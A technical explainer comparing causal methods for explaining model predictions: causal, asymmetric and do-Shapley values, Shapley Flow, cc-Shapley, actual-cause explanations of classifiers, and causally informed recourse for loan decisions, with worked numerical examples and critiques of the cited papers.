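| High income | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Low income | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| All applicants | 260 of 400 (65%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The analyst's graph implies that job and savings are unrelated among applicants with the same income, and the first two rows are consistent with this. A colleague thinks that job and savings each affect income but are otherwise unrelated. His graph implies equal percentages in the last row, but they differ, so the records are inconsistent with his graph. There are 25 ways to draw arrows among three variables without a cycle, and these records are inconsistent with 16 of them.

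Of the nine that remain, six connect all three variables and so, like the perverse analyst's graph, have no missing arrow to test. The other three are:

- job → income → savings
- savings → income → job
- job ← income → savings

The three graphs fit the records equally well but predict different results from interventions. If a programme gave everyone a secure job, the first graph predicts that 75% would have a high income and 65% high savings. Under the other two, the job affects neither income nor savings, so the share with high savings stays at 50%. The analyst can rule out the second and third graphs if she knows that applicants had their jobs before they earned the income, but the table doesn't include that information. Even then, education might affect both job and income while the job has no effect, which would produce the same pattern in the records.

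With real data, a test at the 5% level rejects about one true independence in twenty, and a small sample can cause it to miss a real dependence. An analyst who revises a graph after a failed test should check the new version on fresh data, because it will tend to fit the data that prompted the revision.

The bicycle chain graph can't fail such a test, because every group has arrows to all later groups and all the features within a group are connected. To make it testable, someone would have to leave out an arrow, for instance by claiming that the trend does not affect the weather directly. Days at the same time of year should then have had similar weather in 2011 and 2012, apart from chance. If they did not, the arrow would have to go back in. This would still not test the order of the groups. If the order were wrong, the Shapley values could be wrong too, and nothing in the rental records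 would reveal the mistake.

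## Dividing a prediction among features with a causal graph

Once someone has supplied a graph, causal Shapley values need only a new value function, which Heskes and colleagues define as:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model, S is a set of features, and x_S are their values in the case at hand. v(S) is what the model would predict on average if someone set these features to those values and the other features responded. Because only v changes, the four axioms still hold.

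### From a graph to an average prediction

Suppose the graph shows every direct cause and no two features share a hidden one. If R is the set of features that nobody has set, then:

P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = ∏ P(X_j | parents of j), with one factor for each feature j in R

The parents of a feature are its direct causes, and any parent in S takes its set value. Without an intervention, the product would have a factor for every feature, but setting a feature removes its factor. A computer can therefore draw the missing features one at a time, causes before effects, and run the model on the completed case. Repeating this many times gives the average.

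*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Age affects education and seniority, and education affects seniority. To find v for education alone, the computer draws an age from the whole workforce, then a seniority that fits that age and the set level of education. For conditional Shapley values, it would draw the age only from people with that level of education, as if education affected age.

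For a chain graph, the product has one factor for each group instead, as in the bicycle example. Its form depends on the group's mark:

- If the features share a hidden cause: P(missing features in the group | earlier groups)
- If the features affect one another: P(missing features in the group | earlier groups, set features in the same group)

Ordinary records are enough to estimate all these probabilities without an experiment. The missing features in a group with a hidden cause still vary together, so the formula requires drawing them jointly. The pseudocode that Heskes and colleagues published draws them independently, which can give a different answer if the model combines those features non-additively.

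### Two features, three answers

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a two-feature model that ignores the first feature. With numbers filled in, the model is f = 10·x₂. Both features average zero in the records, and among cases with a given x₁, x₂ averages 0.5·x₁. The case to explain has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The model predicts 30 for this case and 0 on average, so there are 30 points to divide between the features.

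Knowing x₂ is enough to compute the prediction, so v is 30 for any set that includes x₂. The methods can disagree only about v({x₁}). This is the average prediction, which is 0 if x₂ keeps its usual average of 0, and 10 if x₂ averages 1, the average that goes with x₁ = 2.

| | x₂ keeps its usual average | x₂ takes the average that goes with x₁ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v({x₁}) | 0 | 10 |
| Credits to x₁ and x₂ if x₁ comes first | 0 and 30 | 10 and 20 |
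| Credits to x₁ and x₂ if x₂ comes first | 0 and 30 | 0 and 30 |
| Average over both orders | 0 and 30 | 5 and 25 |

This gives three possible answers for (x₁, x₂). They are (0, 30), (5, 25) and, for a method that counts only the order with x₁ first, (10, 20). Which one a method gives can depend on why the two features vary together:

| Method | Chain: x₁ affects x₂ | Fork: x₂ affects x₁ | Confounder: a hidden cause affects both | Cycle: each affects the other |
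| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) |
| Conditional | (5, 25) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (10, 20) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) |
| Causal | (5, 25) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) |
| Asymmetric causal | (10, 20) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) |

In the chain, x₁ could be the season, x₂ the temperature and f a forecast of bicycle rentals. In the fork, x₁ could be the temperature, x₂ the season and f a forecast of hotel bookings. Heating the city would not change the season, so temperature should get no credit in a model that uses only the season, but conditional values give it 5 points.

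All four columns use the same records and model. The causal answer changes from (5, 25) to (0, 30) only because a person made a different assumption about x₁ and x₂.

### Direct and indirect effects

The method can also divide each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is how much the average prediction changes when the model receives the feature's actual value and the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature to that value also changes the distribution of those other features. In the chain, all 5 points for x₁ are indirect, because the model does not use x₁ itself.

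When a model uses both features, x₁ can receive both direct and indirect credit. Suppose f = 5·x₁ + 10·x₂, so the prediction for the same case is 40, and assume the chain in which x₁ affects x₂. If x₁ comes first, it gets 10 points directly and 10 through x₂, which leaves 20 for x₂. If x₂ comes first, it gets 30 points, and x₁ gets only its direct 10. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ receives 10 direct and 5 indirect points, and x₂ receives 25.

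### Putting causes first

Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders that reveal causes before their effects. For the 25-degree summer day, season's ordinary Shapley value was 500 rentals. Season affects temperature, so only orders that reveal season first count, and its asymmetric value is the 1,000 rentals it is credited with in those orders.

These values give up the symmetry axiom, which Frye and colleagues think is sometimes undesirable. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information about the prediction, so symmetry splits the credit equally. Someone who knows which is the cause may want to give it all the credit. The other three axioms hold for any choice of weights on the orders. One can also count only the orders that put effects first, which favours immediate causes. Frye and colleagues used a variant of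 this in their college admissions test.

The main practical advantage is that a partial ordering is enough, as Frye and colleagues showed with their census model of income. They averaged each feature's contribution to the probability of the correct answer over the data. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the accuracy. They considered this a lot because the model was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common answer. The credit comes mostly from later features that sex helps to predict, such as marital status, occupation and working hours, so the result doesn't mean that the model responds strongly to the sex input.

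But an ordering alone can't fix every mistake. Frye and colleagues fill in unknown features by correlation, so their method still credits x₁ with 5 points in the confounder column of the table, where setting x₁ would change nothing. The asymmetric causal version removes this credit by filling in unknown features by intervention. In both asymmetric versions, the credits can change abruptly when someone adds an arrow that has no effect.

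In the chain, the symmetric causal method gives (5, 25) and the asymmetric one gives (10, 20). Heskes and colleagues find some support for each in psychology. One line of work suggests that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios, which is similar to averaging over orders. Another suggests that, in a sequence of events, people mainly credit or blame the root cause. Neither tested explanations of machine learning models, so it remains unclear which version to use.

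### Two days of bicycle rentals

Heskes and colleagues then applied their ordering of trend, season and weather to the real bicycle data. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, on a random 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest. They assumed that the features jointly followed a multivariate bell curve, which makes it easy to draw missing values. This assumption can't be accurate for the two season numbers, cosyear and sinyear, because each pair of values lies on a circle.

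Marginal values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values gave season much more of the credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter.

The difference is easiest to see on October 10 and December 3, 2012, the two 13-degree days for which the model predicted similar numbers of rentals. Since cosyear runs from −1 on January 1 to +1 on July 1, it was about −0.15 on the October day and −0.88 on the December day. The three methods compared as follows:

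- Marginal values gave roughly the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature.
- Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on cosyear.
- Causal values gave credit to both temperature and cosyear, and explained the two days differently.

Filling in features by correlation rather than by intervention made almost no difference to the asymmetric values. The two versions are identical if the features in every group are marked as affecting one another, and only the season group was marked differently.

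Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it balances the two extremes. But some of this balance comes from the arithmetic. In the two-feature chain, (5, 25) is halfway between (0, 30) and (10, 20) because half of the orders put x₁ first. The bicycle study shows that the choice of method can substantially change an explanation of a real model, but not which explanation is correct, because nobody knows the correct split for these two days.

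### Crediting arrows instead of features

Two of the three answers for the chain, (0, 30) and (10, 20), are compatible if the credit goes to the graph's arrows rather than to features. Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduced in 2021, assigns credit this way. It starts from a baseline case and passes the new values along the arrows until they reach the model's output. Each arrow's credit is the change in output when it passes on its new value, averaged over the possible orders in which the changes can travel.

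To apply this to the example, let x₂ = 0.5·x₁ + u, where u stands for everything else that affects x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, u must be 2. If the baseline sets all of them to zero, the credits are:

| Arrow | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| x₁ → x₂ | 10 |
| u → x₂ | 20 |
| x₂ → prediction | 30 |
| x₁ → prediction | 0 |

The arrows into the prediction carry 0 from x₁ and 30 from x₂, which is the marginal answer. The arrows out of the root causes carry 10 from x₁ and 20 from u, the other influences on x₂. This matches the asymmetric answer, except that the 20 goes to u instead of x₂. The credit entering x₂ equals the credit leaving it, and the total is 30 across any cut that separates the root causes from the prediction.

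*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Shapley Flow as unifying several Shapley methods, including the asymmetric one. A reader who sees all the arrows doesn't have to choose between crediting the immediate cause and crediting the root cause. But someone has to supply a graph with individual arrows and a function for each feature, and the reader has to interpret more numbers.

### Fitting one causal model for every calculation

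The main difficulty with many features is computing v(S) for every set, since twenty features form more than a million sets. Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022 with the value function E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y can be an outcome in the world or the output of a model. If Y is a model's output, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values. The researchers' method accepts a full graph, including hidden common causes, but it needs a separate statistical formula for each set, and estimating the terms in that formula often requires training new models.

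Parafita and colleagues replace all these formulas with one SCM. They take the graph as given, train flexible functions for its variables until the SCM reproduces the distribution of the records, and simulate each intervention in it. The learned functions need not be the true ones if the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the records determine it completely. Any SCM that has the right graph and reproduces that distribution then gives the right answer.

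They tested this on generated data for which they could calculate the true values, repeating the experiment 30 times. The SCMs that reproduced the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear SCM did badly. This supports the theory, but every SCM in the test had the correct graph. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong graph can make the values wrong, and their method doesn't protect against this.

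The same approach can explain either a model or the world. Take the winter day in the invented city with 15 degrees and 2,700 rentals. An average day has 3,500 rentals, and the trained rental model also predicts 3,500 for this day. If season affects temperature, the do-Shapley values are:

| To explain | Season | Temperature | Unexplained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual rentals, compared with the average | −1,250 | +250 | +200 | −800 |
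| The model's prediction, compared with the average | −500 | +500 | none | 0 |

The prediction is average because the season lowers it by as much as the unusually warm weather raises it. In the city itself, the season matters more because it also affects rentals directly. The 200 unexplained rentals are the noise on that day. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder is attributed to the noise if the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden cause links the outcome to the features.

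### Skipping redundant calculations

In the two-feature example, v({x₁, x₂}) equals v({x₂}), because x₁ has no further effect once x₂ is set. Parafita and colleagues use the graph to find such cases. If the features already set block every path from another feature to the outcome, the computer can leave that feature out and reuse an earlier result.

In tests on random graphs with up to 20 features, the method needed a calculation for only about 10% of the sets in the larger graphs when each possible arrow had a 10% chance of being present. In a timing test on smaller graphs, it was about ten times as fast as calculating everything and twice as fast as only storing repeated results.

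The benefit was much smaller with 100 variables. Training the SCM took 16 seconds, and explaining one case with 1,000 randomly chosen orders took 21 minutes and 14 seconds, compared with 26 minutes and 1 second without any shortcut. A sample of 1,000 orders covers so few of the possible sets of variables that two sampled sets seldom reduce to the same set.

There is also no benefit if every feature has an arrow straight to the outcome, as happens when someone explains a model that takes every feature as an input. Parafita and colleagues reply that models should not use all the available features. That may be good advice for building a model, but someone explaining an existing model has to accept its inputs.

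*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) goes further by sorting all the sets into classes whose members must have the same v. Evaluating one set from each class is then enough to compute the do-Shapley values exactly. A chain of 20 features in which only the last directly affects the outcome has 21 classes, including one for the empty set. If every feature directly affects the outcome, each of the 1,048,576 sets is its own class.

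They counted the classes for 156 real data sets and found that the number was often far below the maximum. When there isn't time to evaluate every class, their method estimates the values from the classes it has evaluated. Once the method had evaluated them all, its error fell to the limit of computer precision. Two leading general-purpose estimators still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations.

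These tests measure only the accuracy of the calculation. Witter and colleagues used a discovery algorithm to learn a graph for each data set and treated it as the truth, so a small error means the Shapley values are accurate for that graph. They also chose data sets small enough that they could check the results against a full calculation.

Witter and colleagues' most useful result for practitioners may be a way to check before starting that every effect is identifiable. Parafita and colleagues checked each set of features when the calculation reached it, so one failure near the end would waste all the earlier work. Witter and colleagues prove that the Shapley values are identifiable exactly when the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so 20 checks are enough for 20 features. If any check fails, the analyst needs further assumptions or other variables.

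### Weighting by a discovered graph

Ng and colleagues try to avoid asking people for the graph. Their Causal SHAP method uses the PC algorithm to find one and the IDA algorithm to estimate how strongly each feature affects the outcome. PC often doesn't determine the direction of some arrows, so IDA considers the graphs that remain possible, and the method uses an average strength for each arrow. To get a feature's total strength, it multiplies the strengths along each path from the feature to the outcome and adds the products.

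The method fills in unknown features according to the graph, as causal Shapley values do, but it also multiplies each feature's credit by that feature's share of the total strength. It then rescales the credits to add up to the prediction minus the average.

Suppose the outcome in the two-feature chain really is 10·x₂. The strength of x₁ is then 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the strength of x₂ is 10, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The causal answer (5, 25) becomes about (1.7, 16.7) after weighting and (2.7, 27.3) after rescaling. This counts the strength of x₁'s effect twice, once in v and once in the weight. The answer also depends on units, unless someone first puts the features on a common scale. Recording x₁ in units one-tenth the size would divide its strength by ten and reduce its credit from 2.7 to about 0.3, although the case is the same.

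Ng and colleagues prove that the weighted credits are consistent, meaning that a feature's credit can't fall if its contributions to the model stay the same or grow. This property doesn't hold after rescaling, although they say it does. Take two independent features with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 that each contribute 5 points to a prediction. Their rescaled credits are 3.3 and 6.7. If the second feature's contribution grows to 25, the first feature's credit falls to 2.7, even though its contribution is still 5.

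They also report that, in experiments on generated and real data, Causal SHAP gave less credit to features that merely correlate with the outcome. This is useful for learning about the world but could be harmful when checking a model. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, and the discovered graph correctly has no path from sales to drownings, Causal SHAP gives sales no credit, however much the model relies on them.

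### When the outcome causes the features

All the examples so far have features that come before the outcome. In medicine, the outcome often causes the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that ordinary feature importance is then easy to misread, and illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

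Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose reading. A large breakfast can account for high glucose, so for a reading of 133, the equations give a 99.8% chance of diabetes if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 20, 47% if it was 60, and 0.1% if it was 100. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, which a reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

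Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until someone takes into account glucose, which both of them affect. Ability and parental wealth are linked among admitted students for the same reason.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values (the "cc" stands for causal context) observe the feature of interest but set the others by intervention:

importance of X_j given S = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it is no longer evidence about diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. Glucose still gets positive credit, because when someone has set the breakfast, the observed glucose level is evidence about diabetes.

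Most of the other causal methods they compare don't give this result. For diabetes itself, do-Shapley values give no credit to either feature, because neither causes it. Causal Shapley values for a model that predicts diabetes still assign negative credit to a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe call this false, but it correctly describes the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrates rise and glucose stays fixed. The negative credit comes only from the order in which glucose is fixed first. If breakfast comes first and glucose responds, the average prediction of a well-fitted model stays at 15%.

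Asymmetric Shapley values leave out that order, so for a well-fitted model they give credit to glucose but not to breakfast, as cc-Shapley values do. Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric Shapley values treat intermediate steps inconsistently. They can credit a feature that affects the outcome only through another feature, but they give no credit to a feature that the outcome affects only through another feature.

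Martin and Haufe also tested how often context distorts importance. They generated 3,000 linear SCMs with eight features and measured the importance of one feature by itself, with a second feature observed, and with that second feature set. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance greatly, while setting it left that importance almost unchanged. They used a LiNGAM algorithm to find the graphs, and the generated data met its assumptions, so the graphs would probably be harder to find in real data.

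In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but conditional Shapley values gave it negative credit. The cc-Shapley values were positive. On real measurements of eight proteins, the two methods disagreed about a protein called PKC as a predictor of another, PKA. PKC by itself had a slightly positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values preserved this association, while the conditional values were mixed or negative. Nobody knows the correct importance of PKC here, so agreement with the simple association is only weak evidence for cc-Shapley.

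Looking at each feature alone would avoid this problem but miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. Their example doesn't work, because knowing that one flip is 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5. An outcome that is 1 exactly when the flips differ would work, since knowing only one flip doesn't help predict it.

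The cc-Shapley values generally don't add up to the prediction minus the average, so they don't divide a prediction the way the other methods do. They also require two fitted models for each feature and each set of other features, and Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations. Their method is better suited to studying what features reveal about an outcome than to explaining what a particular model does.

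### What the software offers

The shapr package for R, which has a companion for Python, now computes conditional, causal and asymmetric Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues adapted an earlier version for their bicycle study, mostly by changing how it drew the missing features. The user can enter the groups and their marks, and can now also restrict the calculation to orders that put causes first. These options can produce every row of the table for the two-feature example.

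The package doesn't accept a graph with individual arrows, or hidden causes that link different groups. Parafita and colleagues provide code with their paper that handles both, as long as the effects are identifiable.

The name of the "interventional" option for tree models in the more popular SHAP package can mislead users, because the option computes marginal values and takes no causal graph.

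## Explaining one decision by its causes and by what would change it

A feature attribution gives every feature a number. Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants something shorter, either the reason for the refusal or a change that would lead to approval. These can involve different features. For example, an applicant may be refused because of a past bankruptcy, which she can't undo, but a higher income might still get her the loan.

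### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and Dana has both. The bank would have approved her with either one alone. So if a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither her income nor her savings caused the approval.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, is designed for such cases. In the modified version that Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

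- the facts and the outcome both hold
- the outcome would not have happened if those facts had been different, possibly while certain other variables stayed fixed at their actual values
- no smaller set of facts passes the same test.

Dana's income and savings pass the test as a pair, and neither passes alone. Each is therefore part of a cause.

The answer changes if Dana's savings come from her income, so that a high income always produces high savings and a low income never does. Without her high income, Dana would not have had high savings either, so the income is now an actual cause by itself. Her savings are no longer part of a cause, because the pair is not the smallest set that passes. The bank's rule and Dana's application are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about where savings come from differs. Chockler and Halpern give an abstract version of this example.

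In Halpern's sense, an explanation must also guarantee the outcome. It is relative to the situations that the listener considers possible, and a set of facts qualifies if:

- bringing about the facts would produce the outcome in all of those situations
- wherever the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause
- no smaller set of facts would do
- the facts and the outcome hold together in at least one of the situations.

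If Dana's income and savings are unrelated, "she has a high income" is a complete explanation, and "she has high savings" is another. If the bank also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, a high income no longer guarantees approval, so the explanation has to add that Dana has had no recent bankruptcy. For a listener who already knows this, her high income is enough to explain the approval.

The requirement about actual causes rules out some misleading explanations. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes an office building where any fire sets off sprinklers that put it out. As long as the sprinklers work, a fire guarantees that the building will not burn down. But the fire does not cause the building to survive, and it would be wrong to start one to protect the building.

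### Applying the definition to classifiers

To apply these definitions to a classifier, Chockler and her co-authors treat it as a simple causal model in which the inputs determine the output and no input affects another. This is reasonable for an image, since painting over one pixel doesn't change the others. Chockler and Halpern prove that, if the inputs can also take any combination of values and at least one combination would change the output, the requirement about actual causes follows from the rest of the definition. A program then only has to find a smallest set of pixels that guarantees the classification. Chockler and Halpern also show that the definition can explain a negative answer, such as the classification of a scan as containing no tumour, which has been difficult to do with other approaches.

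*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool that finds approximate explanations without access to the classifier's internals. ReX ranks the parts of an image by their responsibility for the classification, then uses the ranking to build a small set of pixels that is enough for the same classification when the rest of the image is set to a neutral value. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX found smaller explanations than the tools they compared it with. People choose the neutral value, and black, for example, is neutral only if the classifier does not treat black areas as evidence.

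An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that would have to change before this one made a difference. Dana's income would make a difference only if her savings were low, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. If the bank had required both a high income and high savings, each would have had a responsibility of 1.

This measure gives a known right answer for small logical formulas, which Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used to test explanation methods. They generated ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained neural networks to compute them with perfect accuracy. They then compared each method's importance scores with the true responsibilities, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match. For formulas with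 ten variables, some of the results were:

| Method | Formulas with only AND and OR | Formulas that may also contain NOT and XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX, a version of ReX for this task | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |

(XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and Saliency all use the network's internals.)

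B-ReX had the lowest distance at every size, but it was also the only one of these methods designed to estimate responsibility. Shapley values measure each feature's share of the difference between a prediction and an average, and a large distance doesn't mean they get that share wrong. The test mainly shows that B-ReX approximates responsibility well and that Shapley values can't be used as a substitute for responsibility. B-ReX also did best in almost every test on an older measure, the share of cases in which a method's top features exactly matched the relevant ones. The exception was a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, where B-ReX scored 64%, against 77% for Saliency and 73% for DeepLift.

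Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues warn that assuming that inputs are independent may give inaccurate results for other tabular data. Beckers proves that when no input affects another, several different notions of a guarantee become equivalent, and so do several notions of what would have changed the outcome. Software that assumes independence therefore can't distinguish the two versions of Dana's case.

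### When a decision has steps

Even with independent inputs, the two-layer model can miss the reason for a decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Old Boys' Club Bank that rejects all women outright and checks only men's credit. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, it would have checked her credit and still refused her, and if her credit had been good, it would still have refused her because she is a woman.

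In a two-layer model, gender and credit together are the actual cause, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. But the bank never looked at Alice's credit. To capture this, the causal model needs another variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause by itself. If we improve her credit instead, she still doesn't get the loan. Urbaniak and colleagues call a variable held fixed in this way a witness.

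A second bank might check credit first, reject anyone who fails, and then reject the remaining women. It would approve the same people as the first bank, but the cause of Alice's refusal would be her credit. Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish the two banks, so anyone explaining the refusal has to know or assume the steps of the decision.

Holding a variable fixed can also reveal discrimination that a simpler test misses. In an example from Beckers, a company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Changing a candidate's religion would never change the outcome, so an audit that checked only for such a change would find no discrimination. But if we hold Cindy's vote on a religious candidate fixed and change his religion, neither Billy nor Cindy objects and the company hires him. Beckers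 therefore proposes to define fairness by whether a protected characteristic is an actual cause of the outcome along an unacceptable route.

### Scores instead of a yes or no

Actual causation as usually defined has practical limits. It gives a yes-or-no answer, researchers developed it mainly for models without chance, and checking it can require a search through exponentially many combinations of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average that they call probabilistic causal impact. To score one variable, a computer repeats these steps many times:

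1. Draw the noise, a set of variables to change that includes the one of interest, and a set of witnesses to hold fixed.
2. Run the causal model with the chosen variables at their actual values.
3. Run it again with the same noise and witnesses, but with the chosen variables at different values.
4. Score the pair of results. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is 1 if the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise.

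They applied this to a version of the bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects everyone it does not check, and occasionally departs from the result of the check. For Alice, gender scored 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without a witness, credit scored higher than gender, at 0.240 and 0.210 respectively.

Urbaniak and colleagues think credit should get some of the responsibility because the bank might have checked Alice. But their figures imply that about 78% of credit's score comes from simulated cases where the bank did not check her. In those cases, better credit alone never gets Alice the loan, so credit scores only when the method changes it together with gender. If the analyst allowed only one variable to change at a time, gender would score about four times as much as credit instead of 1.3 times. The sizes of these scores therefore depend heavily on a setting the analyst has to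 choose.

The gain in speed is clearer. On a family of test problems with known answers and a limit of one hour for each problem size, exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampling method still identified more than 85% of the causes correctly at about 60. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran the sampling method on a commercial model that estimates property values, where it spread responsibility over many more variables than the SHAP software did. Nobody knows the right answer for that model, so they claim only that the method is feasible there. The sampling method also needs a full structural causal model (SCM).

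### Turning a causal graph into a sentence

Structural Causal Explanation requires less input and produces an answer in words. Its algorithm uses the causal graph, the sign of each effect and, if available, the effect's strength. In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) assume that a user's beliefs about a subject can take the form of a structural causal model, though they note that this may be true of only parts of a person's mental model.

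In their example, a doctor asks why a patient named Hans has bad mobility. "Bad" means below average, so the algorithm first checks that the question is valid. Hans's mobility is 26.2 and the average is 35.6, so it is. The doctor believes that age affects food habits and health, that food habits affect health, and that health affects mobility. Starting from mobility, the algorithm works backwards through these causes and compares Hans with the average at each step:

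| Assumed effect | Hans compared with the average | Word in the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better health improves mobility | Health and mobility are both below average | "because" |
| Higher age harms health | Age is above average, health below | "because" |
| Better food habits improve health | Food habits are above average, health below | "although" |

Another rule adds "mostly" to the cause assumed to have the strongest effect, which for health is age. The resulting answer is that Hans has bad mobility because he is in bad health, and that his health is bad mostly because he is old, although he eats well.

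Zečević and colleagues compared this with CXPlain, a method that trains a second model to estimate how important each input is to a prediction. CXPlain ranked age first, food habits second and health last. It did not show that only health affects mobility directly, or that age and food habits have opposite effects. These details help the reader, but the algorithm did not discover them. They came from the graph and signs, which CXPlain had no way to use.

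The algorithm also accepts graphs learned from data, and its sentences can make errors in those graphs easy to notice. A discovery method that assumes linear effects learned a wrong graph from Hans's data, in which the effects are not linear. It added an arrow directly from age to mobility and represented good food habits as harmful. The resulting sentence attributed Hans's bad health mostly to his good food habits. A doctor would spot this error immediately, perhaps more easily than a wrong sign in a table of coefficients. In a small experiment with ten data points per graph, Zečević and colleagues also penalised a discovery method for graphs that contradicted known explanations. The learned graphs had fewer false arrows, but the researchers call for more experiments.

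However, "because" in these sentences means only that a cause and its effect differ from the average in the directions that the graph predicts. If a patient has slightly below-average health and a broken leg that is not in the graph, the algorithm would attribute his bad mobility to his health, even if better health would hardly have helped. Likewise, "mostly" depends on how strongly a cause affects people in general, so it can apply to a cause on which this patient is almost average. Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, acknowledge that the algorithm's "why" is not directly tied to counterfactuals.

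They also say that the original version handles only small systems that don't change over time. Their extension allows causes from earlier moments, so Hans's mobility now can depend on his mobility last year. It also produces a separate sentence for each variable. The original algorithm doesn't cover hidden common causes either. It explains why Hans has bad mobility, which is a fact about the world. To explain a model's prediction about Hans, someone would have to add that prediction to the graph.

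### Finding a change that leads to approval

Suppose a bank approves an application if income + 2 × savings is at least 100, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20 scores 90, so the bank refuses her.

The standard counterfactual explanation in machine learning, which Wachter and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a similar input that the model would have approved. If only her income can change, it has to rise by 10, to 60. If her income and savings can both change, the nearest approved input in straight-line distance has an income of 52 and savings of 24.

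Both answers describe the bank's rule correctly. As advice, though, the first assumes that the applicant's savings would stay at 20 if she earned more, and the second assumes that 1,000 of extra income is as hard to obtain as 1,000 of extra savings. If the rule used other features, such as age, the nearest approved input might require her to be younger, which is impossible.

Recourse means an action that a person can take to obtain a different decision, so it has to allow for whatever else the action changes. Suppose savings = 0.3 × income + noise. The calculation uses the same three steps as the counterfactual for a winter day in the bicycle city:

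1. Abduction: an income of 50 accounts for savings of 15. She has 20, so her noise is 5.
2. Action: set her income to a new value, I.
3. Prediction: her savings become 0.3 × I + 5, so her score becomes I + 2 × (0.3 × I + 5) = 1.6 × I + 10.

The score reaches 100 when I = 56.25. She therefore needs 6.25 more income instead of 10, because her savings also rise by 1.875.

Karimi and colleagues used a loan example of this kind to argue for recourse based on interventions. In Beckers's version, an applicant who earns 75,000 needs to earn about 100,000 if her savings stay fixed, but only about 85,000 if they rise with her income. Mahajan and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2019, called causally constrained counterfactuals, which requires the approved input to respect known causal relationships. For our applicant, an income of 60 with savings of 20 would not meet this requirement, because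 her savings would be 23 at that income.

Ignoring these effects made the advice too demanding here, but it can also make advice fail. Suppose the better-paid job is in a more expensive city, so that each additional 1 of income reduces her savings by 0.3. If she then earns 10 more, as the standard explanation suggests, the bank will refuse her again:

| What happens | Income | Savings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
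| Income rises by 10 and savings stay fixed | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Income rises by 10 and savings follow it | 60 | 23 | 106 |
| Income rises by 6.25 and savings follow it | 56.25 | 21.875 | 100 |
| Income rises by 6.25, but she then spends 5 of her savings | 56.25 | 16.875 | 90 |
| Income rises by 10 in the expensive city | 60 | 17 | 94 |

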